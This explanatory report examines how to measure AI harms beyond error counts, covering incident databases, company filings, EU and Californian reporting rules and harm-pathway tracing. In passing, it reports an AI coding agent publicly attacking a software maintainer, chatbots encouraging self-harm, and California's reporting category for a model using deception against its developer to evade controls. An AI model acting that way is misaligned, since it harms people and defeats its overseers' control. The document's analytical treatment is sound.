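# Measuring cascading and compounding harms from AI, beyond counting errors

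## What an error count records and what it leaves out

Measuring harm from AI means finding out how much worse off people are because of an AI system, and most attempts begin with a count. Developers count wrong answers on a test. Researchers and journalists collect reports of accidents, scams and wrongful arrests. Public bodies that plan to buy a system list what could go wrong and score each item. These counts are easy to produce, and they let people compare systems and years. But they treat every item as one unit, so a mistake that an official corrects the same afternoon can count as much as one that makes somebody lose their home. Counting works least well for harms that spread from one institution to another or make each other worse.

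An *error* is one wrong output or decision by an AI system, such as a match to the wrong face or the refusal of a valid claim. A *harm* is an outcome that leaves a person or group worse off than they would have been without the AI system or its error. An *incident* is a discrete, reported or recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.

Harm is the hardest of these to establish, because the definition compares what happened with what would have happened without the system, which nobody can observe. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking AI risks by severity, defines AI harm as physical, psychological or otherwise consequential damage resulting from the use or misuse of AI. An assessor can use this definition to recognize damage, but not to decide how much of it to attribute to the system. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases,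 use a rough test, described in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the main cause.

Incident totals also depend on how "incident" is defined, so two archives can report different totals for the same events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and adopted one that includes near misses. The AI Incident Database also counts near misses as incidents. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "incident" for events that led to actual harm and classifies near misses as "hazards".

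Errors and harms can occur separately. A chatbot's wrong answer harms nobody if nobody relies on it, and under the guide by Atherton and McGregor it usually does not count as an incident. Harm can also occur without an error. For example, a fraudster who uses a deepfake to impersonate someone's relative may be using a tool that works as designed.

One error can set off a series of harms. Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran the photo on a fake ID through Clearview AI, a face-recognition service, which returned a Tennessee woman, Angela Lipps, as a possible suspect. They shared the result with detectives in neighbouring Fargo. Fargo's police chief said the detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photos (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). This mattered because the face on a fake ID may not be that of the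 person using it. A judge signed a warrant on 1 July 2025, and officers arrested Lipps on 14 July. She left jail on Christmas Eve, after her defence had produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes (Sottile, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*). The Jerusalem Post quotes her as saying that she could not pay her bills from jail and lost her house, her car and her dog. By September 2026 she was seeking $10 million (Lacsina, *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*).

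An error count for the face-recognition system would record all this as one false match. Even that is debatable, since the software offered a lead and people turned it into a warrant. The ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, which lists people whom police arrested after relying on face recognition, gives the case one line. The size of the harm is also uncertain. Fargo police told Sottile that they could not determine whether Lipps spent the Tennessee months in jail because she was fighting extradition or because of a probation violation. If it was the probation violation, she would have spent some of that time in jail anyway, and by the definition above that part is not harm from the match.

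### Duration, interaction and spread

Suppose a bank's fraud filter blocks a customer's card at a supermarket till. If the bank lifts the block in ten minutes, the customer pays for the shopping, but if it takes three weeks, the customer borrows money and misses a bill. The filter made one error in either case, but the *duration* of the harm differs. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes how Bill Baine went months without unemployment benefits after the identity service ID.me failed to recognise his face. The fallback was a video appointment, but for several weeks the screen showed the same wait of 2 hours and 47 minutes. A journalist eventually guessed that a poor internet connection was the cause and suggested a library computer in another town. A log of failed face checks would not record how long Baine went without benefits.

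*Persistent harm* is harm that continues after someone has corrected the error or switched the system off. For example, Lipps did not get her house back when the prosecutor and the judge agreed to drop the charges against her in December 2025.

*Interaction* is easiest to see in small things. Losing a phone costs an afternoon, and so does getting locked out of an email account. If both happen on the same day and the email provider sends its recovery code to the lost phone, the owner may be stuck for a week. *Compounding harm* means harms that together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. With D for damage, harms a and b compound when

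D(a and b) > D(a) + D(b).

Two harms interact when one changes how much damage the other does, which is a stronger condition than the two tending to occur together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures could reach civilisational scale, starts from an additive total, in which the overall loss is the sum of the separate losses. The expected total is then the sum of the expected losses, however strongly the losses are correlated. Correlation makes very bad years more likely, but the average changes only if the harms interact. Interaction can also reduce the overall loss, because institutions sometimes absorb or contain a disruption.

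*Spread* occurs when other people or systems copy an error. If a receptionist at a doctor's surgery mistypes a date of birth and the pharmacy, the hospital and the insurer all copy the record, correcting the first entry leaves the copies wrong. *Cascading harm* is harm that passes from one system, institution or person to another that depends on it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" more narrowly, for how components of an AI product affect one another through their inputs and outputs. In the paper's hypothetical case, an employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. The employee ends up with a formal report on file.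 A test of the language model alone would show that it responded sensibly to the prompt it received. Cascading harm in the wider sense also includes effects outside the software, for instance if a manager reads the report and withholds a promotion.

A cascade needs a link through which harm spreads from one system to another. Systems that share a model or a supplier can also fail at the same time without affecting one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends that assessors distinguish the two because they need different remedies, since cutting the link between two systems stops a cascade but doesn't fix a shared fault.

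### Three kinds of counting

The simplest count is the error rate on a test. An evaluator runs the system on cases with known answers and divides the number of wrong outputs by the number of cases. The number of cases, the *denominator*, makes results comparable, since 50 errors in 1,000 decisions is worse than 50 in a million. An error rate is a good measure of how often the system goes wrong on cases like those in the test, but it doesn't measure what happens to the people affected by the outputs.

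Incident databases, by contrast, start with events in the world. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three of them and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, counting each harmful event or ongoing episode once, together with any later lawsuit or investigation. More than two thirds of these incidents came from the OECD's monitor, which relies on news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. The monitor gathers articles on an event for four days, and a model writes the summary and severity label when the event enters the database. The monitor has no regular process for updating that entry as the harm develops over the following year.

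The number of harms covered by a single incident record varies widely. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a user seeking support. They found two records for 2024, which they assessed as two harms, and twelve for 2025, which they assessed as between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. The number of records rose sixfold, while the assessed number of harms rose at least five-thousandfold. Some of the 2025 records described individual people, but one drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users in general. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw incident count combines how readily people report events, how widely they use the systems, and how often use leads to harm.

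Grouping incidents can also change their severity rating. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes how users of the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. A single image might score 2 or 3 on the paper's severity scale, while the whole pattern might score 4 or 5. EU rules already require financial firms to combine related computer incidents that share a root cause, but the AI frameworks it reviews treat each incident separately.

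Some harms also never become an event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, call the AI Incident Database's own definition "eventy", and their review queue had built up a backlog of material that did not fit it. The definition tends to leave out *standing conditions*, which are ongoing and often mild harms across a large population, with no clear start, end or single event. Thomas and Bartolo cite the time a whole public spends on hold with automated offices, and compare such harms to pollution, where many releases that each do little harm add up to a lot.

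Impact assessments, the remaining kind of count, are done before a system is switched on. An assessor lists possible harms and scores each for likelihood and severity. Perset and Aranda give the underlying idea, that risk is a function of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be. In a common form, both scores run from 1 to 5 and the assessor multiplies them. "Wrongful loss of benefit" might get 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity, which makes 8, and "false data reaches a third party" might get 2 and 3, which makes 6. This is better than an error rate because it includes severity. But the severity score depends on how long the assessor imagines the harm will last, and the list leaves out the case where both harms happen to the same person, unless somebody thinks to add it.

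### Two systems with the same error count

Two systems can make the same number of errors and cause very different amounts of harm. Suppose a benefits agency can use system A or system B to decide whether claimants keep receiving money. Either would decide 100,000 claims a year and wrongly cut off 1,000 people. The agency would correct A's errors in two weeks but take nine months to correct B's, perhaps because B's decisions are harder to appeal. B would also send false fraud flags to a register that landlords and lenders read, and 200 people would lose their homes as a result.

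| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided per year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People wrongly cut off | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Time until correction | 2 weeks (0.04 of a year) | 9 months (0.75 of a year) |
| False fraud flag sent to a register | No | Yes |
| People who lose their homes as a result | 0 | 200 |

The two systems score the same on a test of accuracy, so an agency that had only the error rates would buy whichever was even slightly cheaper. If that were A, the agency would make the right choice, but only because of the price. An incident database might never include either system, since Atherton and McGregor expect their archive to under-represent several kinds of harm, including those that occur through ordinary administration. If a newspaper did report the evictions, the database's editors could well treat the people evicted as further victims of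 an incident already on file, and the count would stay at one. An impact assessment is the method most likely to distinguish A from B, provided that the assessor knows about the register and asks how long an appeal takes.

The case includes most of the effects defined above. The wait for correction is an example of duration. The harm cascades from the agency to landlords and lenders through the flag, and the loss of homes persists after the agency has restored the payments. Whether the harms also compound can't be determined from the figures in the table. Having both no income and a fraud flag may be worse than the sum of the two harms, since savings might have persuaded a wary landlord and a clean record might have secured a loan.

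Other fields faced these problems long before AI. Public health researchers had to compare diseases that kill a few people with diseases that disable many for years, so burden-of-disease studies combine the number of people affected with severity and duration. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the public-health approach to AI and warns that population averages can conceal harms concentrated in a few groups. Humanitarian agencies assess people who lack food, shelter and safety at the same time. The OECD's definition of an "AI disaster", which may exceed a community's capacity to cope, follows definitions by the UN's disaster-risk office and the Red Cross. Economists developed models of systemic risk to study how one bank's failure brings down others. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) applies the idea to AI and finds definitions under which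 a structural failure can exceed the total of the individual harms. All of these methods rely on existing records, such as death certificates, household surveys or ledgers of what banks owe each other. Evaluators of AI often have nothing comparable, because the companies that run the platforms don't share their usage data.

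## Checking what an existing evaluation can detect

An evaluator seldom starts from nothing. The benefits agency choosing between systems A and B would probably have an accuracy test and an impact assessment already, and in some countries the supplier would have a legal duty to report serious incidents. Before collecting new data, the evaluator should find out which differences between A and B these could register at all. Four questions settle most of it:

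1. What is the unit? Whatever adds one to the total may be a wrong output, a harmed person, an event or a type of risk.
2. How far from the model does the measurement take place? It may stop at the output, continue to what a user does with the output, or extend to what happens at other institutions.
3. What period does it cover? Some evaluators take a single reading before launch, and others follow the affected people for months.
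4. Can it combine events? Assessors may have a rule for grouping errors that share a cause or hit the same person, or they may have to score each one alone.

Documentation often leaves these points vague. A more reliable check is to put pairs of invented cases through the evaluation, with the two cases in a pair alike in every respect but one. If both get the same score, the evaluation cannot detect that difference. For the benefits agency, the pairs might be these:

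| Question | One case | The other case |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A claimant wrongly loses benefits | The claimant also loses their home |
| Distance | A false fraud flag stays in the agency's files | The flag goes to a register that landlords read |
| Period | The agency corrects the error in two weeks | The agency takes nine months |
| Combination | 200 claimants suffer one error each | 50 claimants suffer four errors each |

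The error rate is the same for both cases in every row. A five-point severity scale would probably separate the cases in the first row, but it would separate two weeks from nine months only if its descriptions mention time. Failing to separate the cases in a row matters when someone uses the test's result to argue that a system does little harm, but it is not a defect in a test built for another purpose.

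### Measurements that stop near the model

Most of the measures computing researchers have proposed would fail the rows on distance and period. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers, each meant to show whether an AI system respects an ethical principle such as fairness or privacy. It recorded which part of the system each measure applied to, which hazard (a condition that could lead to harm) the measure could reveal, and which kind of harm might follow. About 57% of the measures applied to the model and 43% to its output, but only 25% applied to the way people interact with the output and 16% to the data. Some measures applied to several parts, so the shares total more than 100%. Measures of a whole system were rare, and most of those concerned energy use.

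Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users then experienced. One of their examples is the HONEST score, the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. A rise in the score is worrying, but the score doesn't measure how many people the language hurt, or how badly.

Measures can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Of the 791 measures, 205 fell under "social system harm", the category for large-scale effects on society. All 205 concerned either how well people can understand a system or its energy use and carbon emissions, and none dealt with cultural, economic or political damage. An agency that used one of these measures to check for harm to society would learn nothing from it about evictions.

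None of the papers discussed how to use their measures for long-term monitoring, although a few tracked energy use or emissions through training and deployment. Only 213 measures, or 27%, came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the threshold. Practitioners often fall back on rules of thumb, such as requiring a disadvantaged group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group.

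These figures describe what researchers proposed, which may differ from what companies and public bodies use. The database search covered papers up to August 2023, so it missed most work on today's chatbots and agents. One researcher did most of the classifying. The finding about untraced harms is probably the most reliable, since a single counterexample among the 257 papers would have disproved it.

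Testing the finished product instead of the model closes only part of the gap, according to Neumann and Singh. They argue that auditors mostly test either a foundation model (a large general model on which other companies build products) or the finished product without examining its parts. System prompts, safety filters, databases and outside services sit between the two, often under the control of different companies, and each can amplify, dampen or cancel the effect of another. In their example of the overwhelmed employee, a test of the finished chatbot would reveal the unwarranted crisis report, but not whether the database, the outside classifier or the language model was at fault, or which company should fix it.

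They therefore want auditors to examine the interactions between components, in addition to testing models. This is difficult because each company usually has access only to its own components, and because an AI agent may choose its tools while it runs, so the chain of components can differ from one request to the next. The argument is conceptual and the employee is hypothetical, so it gives an evaluator a reason to check interactions but no estimate of how often they cause harm. To measure the size of a harm, it may be enough to test the whole product and then check what happened to its users. Auditing the interactions becomes worthwhile when somebody has to fix the fault, or when the same component is used in several products.

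### Harms missing from company filings

The choice of unit can exclude a harm even when the record covers a long period and a whole company. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must publish their material risks, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The unit is therefore a type of risk to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well these filings cover harm to people other than investors. Of their 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a company that had filed both before and after the event. For each of these, they used a list of 24 risk types to check whether the company had disclosed the type of risk involved in the incident.

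In 950 cases, half the total, the company did not disclose the risk type before or after the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues also sorted the incidents by where the harm arose. The table omits seven incidents whose risk type the company had disclosed and then dropped.

| Where the harm arose | Incidents | Risk type never disclosed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the system's capabilities and output | 1,107 | 484 | 44% |
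| In people's use of the system | 472 | 276 | 58% |
| In wider social systems | 315 | 190 | 60% |

The high figure for wider systems comes almost entirely from social system harms, which suggests that disclosure does not simply get worse with distance from the model. The paper classes 169 incidents as social system harms, here meaning damage to the supply of information, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. Companies disclosed the risk type for only four of them, and the share disclosed was close to zero wherever the harm arose. The bottom row of the table includes 103 of the 169. Without those, it has 212 incidents, of which 87 to 91 (41% to 43%) had an undisclosed risk type, about the same share as in the top row. Harm that arose in people's use of a system does seem to go undisclosed more often, even after a similar correction.

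Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. A person whose privacy a company has violated can complain or sue, but few individuals have a claim when the news supply deteriorates. In one of their examples, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed no risk of that type in its filings before or after. Chance probably doesn't explain why companies disclosed so few social system harms in advance. They disclosed 1%, compared with 29% when the researchers randomly shuffled risk types among each company's incidents within a year. But the researchers could not observe costs, so they cannot tell whether the missing harms cost the companies nothing or the companies left the costs out.

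An improvement in the total can also hide a type of harm that companies still rarely disclose. The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms it was still 96% from 2024 onwards. Even the overall figures understate non-disclosure, because a general sentence about AI risk could count as disclosure. The sample also leaves out unlisted companies, including OpenAI, which the researchers link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

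### Ten incidents and an escalation rule

Incident rules have a different job from filings: they should pick out, soon after an event, the cases that need a response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried out a framework of eight criteria for deciding which incidents call for international coordination. An assessor works through it in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
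2. Does the incident fall outside the scope of the rules, as military uses often do?
3. Is it one of a few events that call for escalation whatever the harm, such as help with a biological weapon, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of the developer's control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one cluster.
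5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The outcome is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard". Ten incidents gave five, two and three of these.

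| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with an AI coding tool; sexualised deepfakes from Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian-funded influence campaign; websites that planted propaganda in chatbots' training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; a developer's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

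The exercise is useful because it shows where the steps broke down. Its result of five out of ten is not a detection rate, because Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents to cover particular kinds of risk, tested a framework they had designed themselves, and acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently. They also varied the facts of each case, such as the number of countries affected, to find the point at which the outcome changed. The paired cases above are based on the same idea.

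The severity step caused the most problems. When the assessors used the scale's quantified descriptions, the deepfakes and the psychological harm each scored level 3 in several categories of harm and level 4 in none. One reason is that the descriptions did not fit the main harms, which were distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity. The other is that assessors score each category separately and have no way to combine the scores. Suppose one incident scores 3 for privacy and 1 for everything else, while another scores 3 for privacy, mental health and family relationships. Neither reaches level 4, so at this step they look equally serious. Adding up the scores would not be a sound fix, because the levels are only ranks, and the difference between 2 and 3 may not equal the difference between 3 and 4.

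Even so, both incidents ended up as "escalate". Gomez and colleagues credit the clustering step, which let assessors judge thousands of images or conversations as a whole. That is hard to reconcile with the level 3 scores. Most likely, the assessors relied on their own judgement that the whole was severe, rather than on the written scale. Another team following the scale's descriptions exactly might have stopped both incidents at the severity step.

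Gomez and colleagues attribute under-detection, both in their own framework and in current law, to four design choices. Some rules require confirmed harm when the danger calls for earlier action. For example, a developer may notice that its model helped someone with a weapon but never learn what that person did next. The World Health Organization avoids this problem with smallpox by requiring countries to report even a single case.

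Most rules also have assessors judge incidents one at a time. This hides the total harm and can make it impossible to determine the cause. Nobody can say whether one conversation with a chatbot worsened a user's delusions, but a comparison across many users might show that such conversations do. Assessors can cluster incidents that share a root cause without proving causation in each case.

An evaluation can also miss cases when its thresholds are too vague to apply. "Serious harm to a person's health", for example, gives a developer no measurable level to test against. Very high numerical thresholds are easy to apply but miss mid-level harms. In the paper's example, a data breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below California's thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage. The EU's rules for computer incidents at financial firms use several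 moderate thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours' duration and a cost above €100,000.

The remaining design choice is to treat everything as an event, including ongoing conditions. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Such a condition has no starting date and always crosses borders, so a rule about events would trigger either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues would instead set a tolerable rate of harm, as banks do for fraud losses. They describe such conditions as harm that is already happening, but OpenAI's figure doesn't establish that, because it counts people with risk factors, some of whom would have had them without a chatbot.

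Better triggers would not solve all of this, because a trigger depends on agreed definitions and on data that someone holds. Developers can observe what their models do but rarely what happens afterward, while doctors and police can observe the aftermath but rarely what the model did. Some patterns are visible to neither group, such as the Russian campaign, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors identified. Pooling every AI developer's usage data would not have revealed it.

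### Reportable incidents in EU and Californian law

In the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results, as the European Commission (2025) quotes it in draft guidance. The results are:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
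- serious harm to property or the environment.

The unit is therefore an event with a grave outcome. The word "indirectly" allows for a long harm pathway, the sequence of causes that leads from an output to a harm. In practice, the provider must know enough to link the harm to its system. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the consolidated text of the reporting duty, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of EU law.

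If the benefits agency were in the EU, the supplier of system B would first have to learn that a landlord had evicted somebody because of a fraud flag. The list does not specifically include losing a home, so the supplier would then have to decide whether the case involved a breach of fundamental rights. The supplier would have to investigate, and could file an incomplete report and complete it later, but Article 73 sets no later date for reporting how the harm developed. It also does not require providers to add up smaller incidents. The closest provision is the shorter deadline for widespread infringements, but that covers breaches of law that affect people in several countries, not the accumulation of minor harms.

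The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act but left the definition and the date of Article 73 unchanged, so the reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But the duty concerns high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. A system already on the market by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is therefore hard to identify a provider that would clearly have to report before December 2027. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance on reporting as a draft after the amendment.

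Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55. This duty matters for chatbots because many of them are not high-risk systems under the Act.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025. Its best-known threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does over $1 billion of property damage. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) quotes this threshold, which is part of the definition of "catastrophic risk", not a minimum for every reportable "critical safety incident". For example, the theft of model weights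 counts once it results in death, bodily injury or property damage, according to Gomez and colleagues, who cite no minimum number of victims.

A fault that seriously injured one person a week for two years would injure 104 people. Because the threshold applies to "a single incident", the fault would pass it only if those injuries counted as one incident. A California State Assembly analysis also lists amendments to the bill that narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. Gomez and colleagues found one exception, for a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls, which developers have to report even if nobody has been harmed.

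### When an error count is enough

Error counts are still useful. Rerunning the same test on every new version costs a developer little, while following the affected people for a year takes staff, consent and money. A test can also reveal a fault before anyone has used the system, whereas a study of evictions can't produce results until people have been evicted. Incident reports come later than tests but sooner than most studies of harm. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one purpose of the reporting duty.

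Counts are also easier to check, because two people can mark the same answers and compare results. Agreement tends to fall when the question is where the harm came from rather than what happened. When Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models code the same incidents, Cohen's kappa was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk and 0.73 to 0.80 for where the harm arose. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

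Because counts are comparable, they can also put pressure on companies. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. They also cite an audit that publicly reported gaps in AI systems' error rates between groups, which the providers later narrowed. A more complete estimate of harm, with wide uncertainty and many assumptions, might have been easier to dispute.

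Whether a count is enough for a particular decision depends on how much harm an average error does. For a system that makes n decisions with error rate e and average harm per error h, the total harm from errors is

H = n × e × h.

If two systems make the same number of decisions and h is the same for both, the one with fewer errors does less harm, and the evaluator doesn't need to measure h. If h might differ, the evaluator can work out how large the difference would have to be to change the choice. Suppose a new version of a system cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%. It does more harm than the old version only if its average error is more than twice as harmful. That is unlikely if the same people use it for the same task, with the same appeals process, so the evaluator can compare the two versions by counting errors.

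Systems A and B fail this check. Their error rates are equal, so any difference in harm per error determines which one does more harm, and people whom B wrongly cuts off wait almost 20 times as long for a correction. B's error rate would have to be about 0.05% instead of 1% for the total time without benefits to be the same, not counting the 200 lost homes.

The formula treats h as fixed, but h may rise with the number of errors if they repeatedly affect the same people or overwhelm the office that handles appeals. Counting errors is safest when somebody catches most of them before acting on them, no other institution receives the output, and errors are about equally harmful. A transcription tool whose user checks every line against the recording is a fair example. Incident totals need more caution than test results because they usually lack a denominator.

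A count is also enough at the opposite extreme, where a single event justifies a decision. If a model gives a user working instructions for a biological weapon, the developer should act on that output without waiting to estimate how many people it might harm.

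## Tracing the path from an error to its harms and deciding where to stop

An evaluation that detects only wrong outputs can still be the starting point for measuring harm if the evaluator finds out where the outputs go. One way is to draw the harm pathway. The evaluator can start without new data, by talking to the staff who act on the outputs, the institutions that receive them and the people the outputs have hurt.

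The evaluator writes one error at the left of the page and lists every system and person that uses the output. For each of them, the evaluator notes what they do with it, what harm can follow, what could stop that harm, and whether the result leads back to an earlier point in the drawing. Anyone who passes something on gets a list of recipients in turn. For system B, which wrongly cuts off benefits and sends false fraud flags to a register, the drawing might look like this in words:

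| Who uses the output | What they do with it | Harm that can follow | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's payments office | Stops the benefit | Nine months without income | A caseworker's check, a fast appeal or an emergency payment |
| The fraud register | Shows the flag to its subscribers | Others treat the claimant as a fraudster | A rule that the agency must confirm a flag before sending it |
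| A lender | Refuses a loan | The claimant can't pay the rent | A call to the claimant to ask about the flag |
| The landlord | Sees the missed rent and the flag, and ends the tenancy | The claimant loses their home | A court or a rent-relief fund |

The path may also loop back. The agency's letters go to the old address, the claimant misses a deadline, and system B treats the missed deadline as another sign of fraud. A slower loop starts if the agency retrains B on its past flags, including the false ones, because B may then flag more people who resemble the claimant. Loops deserve their own mark on the drawing because they can keep a harm going after somebody corrects the first error.

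How finely to divide the boxes is a matter of judgement. Neumann and Singh point out that a content-moderation service is a single component to an outside auditor but several to the people who run it. For measuring harm, it makes sense to split a box only if something inside it could stop the harm or if different organisations control its parts. It also helps to work from both ends, by asking the agency who receives its flags and evicted tenants which letters they got. Each arrow should carry a note of its evidence, because otherwise a recorded case and a guess look the same. The drawing shows only what can happen, and estimating the total spread is a separate task.

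### Choosing what to compare with

The definition of harm allows several comparisons. The evaluator can compare system B with the same system without its errors, with the earlier process (such as caseworkers deciding by hand), or with no AI, meaning what the agency would do today without B. The last two differ if circumstances have changed. For example, an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers can't easily go back to them and might check fewer claims instead.

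Suppose wrongful decisions by the caseworkers used to cost 120 people a year their homes, and a smaller programme of checks today would cost 40 people theirs. The harm from system B then has three different sizes:

| Compared with | Homes lost in the comparison | Homes lost with B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B without its errors | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| The caseworkers, as before | 120 | 200 | 80 |
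| No AI today, with fewer checks | 40 | 200 | 160 |

All of the differences are valid, but they suit different decisions. The relevant figure is 200 for an evicted tenant seeking compensation, because the tenant's complaint is about the error. It is 80 for a review of whether replacing the caseworkers was a mistake, and 160 for a decision about whether to switch B off now. Comparing with the earlier process makes a new system look better than it is whenever the old one was bad. The evaluator should name the comparison before seeing the results, or somebody will be tempted to pick the one that gives the most convenient number.

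The wrong comparison can also leave the harm unknown. According to Thomas and Bartolo, the number of people receiving unemployment benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after the identity service ID.me was introduced. This fall is measured against the earlier process, so it includes both fraudsters whom the new check kept out and genuine claimants whom it failed to recognise. To count the harm, an evaluator would need to know how many people an error-free check would have let through.

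### Harms that need more than one cause

Some of the tenants in the example lose their homes only because two things go wrong together. Suppose that of the 200 lost homes, the nine-month wait alone would have caused 80, the fraud flag alone would have caused 50, and the other 70 needed both. The share attributable to a cause is the part of the harm that would disappear without it:

share = (harm with all causes − harm without this cause) ÷ harm with all causes.

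Correcting errors quickly would save 80 + 70 = 150 homes, or 75%. Abolishing the flag would save 50 + 70 = 120, or 60%. The shares correctly add up to 135%, because both totals include the 70 homes that either measure alone would save. The evaluator shouldn't scale the shares down to fit 100%, because that would cut the figure for quick correction to 56% and understate how many homes it would save.

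The total can also fall below 100%. If the wait and the flag would each have been enough to make a tenant lose their home, removing only one of them would not have prevented the loss, so both get a share of zero for that tenant. An evaluator who tested causes only one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, so it is worth also working out what happens when several are removed together.

Courts and insurers sometimes need shares that add up to the total, so that each home is paid for exactly once. A simple convention is to divide the jointly caused harms equally, which assigns 115 homes to the wait and 85 to the flag. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives the same answer here and also works for more than two causes. But the division is a judgement about fairness, and 115 is not the number of homes that quick correction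 would save.

### Where to stop

The path from an error to its harms has no natural end. A tenant who loses a home may move away from a job, and their children may change schools and fall behind. An evaluator should therefore choose a rule for when to stop before starting to trace the harms.

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of steps, for instance two institutions beyond the agency. This takes little effort and makes results for different systems comparable. It would include the register and the landlord but miss a worse harm at the third institution.

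Tracing can also stop where the agency or its supplier could no longer have prevented the harm. This suits decisions about liability and repair because it includes only what somebody could have done differently. But an organisation can draw the boundary in its own favour. The agency might say it isn't responsible for what landlords do with the register, even though it sent them the flags.

Evaluators who worry about speculation may prefer to stop where the evidence is too weak to distinguish the harm from what would have happened anyway. This keeps guesswork out of the result, but it also leaves out any branch on which nobody keeps records, so keeping fewer records can make the total harm look smaller. If the evaluator uses this rule, the report should list such branches as unmeasured, or readers will assume they contain no harm.

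The best default is probably to stop once no plausible figure for the remaining branches could change the decision. An agency choosing between A and B can stop early, since the long wait and the lost homes are already enough to reject B, but an agency that has to compensate the evicted tenants must trace the harms further. This rule requires the evaluator to make at least a rough guess about each branch left out, and it works better with a time limit, because harm can last for decades.

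### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A case from the Netherlands involves all of these choices. Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, stopped their childcare benefit and ordered them to repay it, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) summarises the findings of the second parliamentary inquiry.

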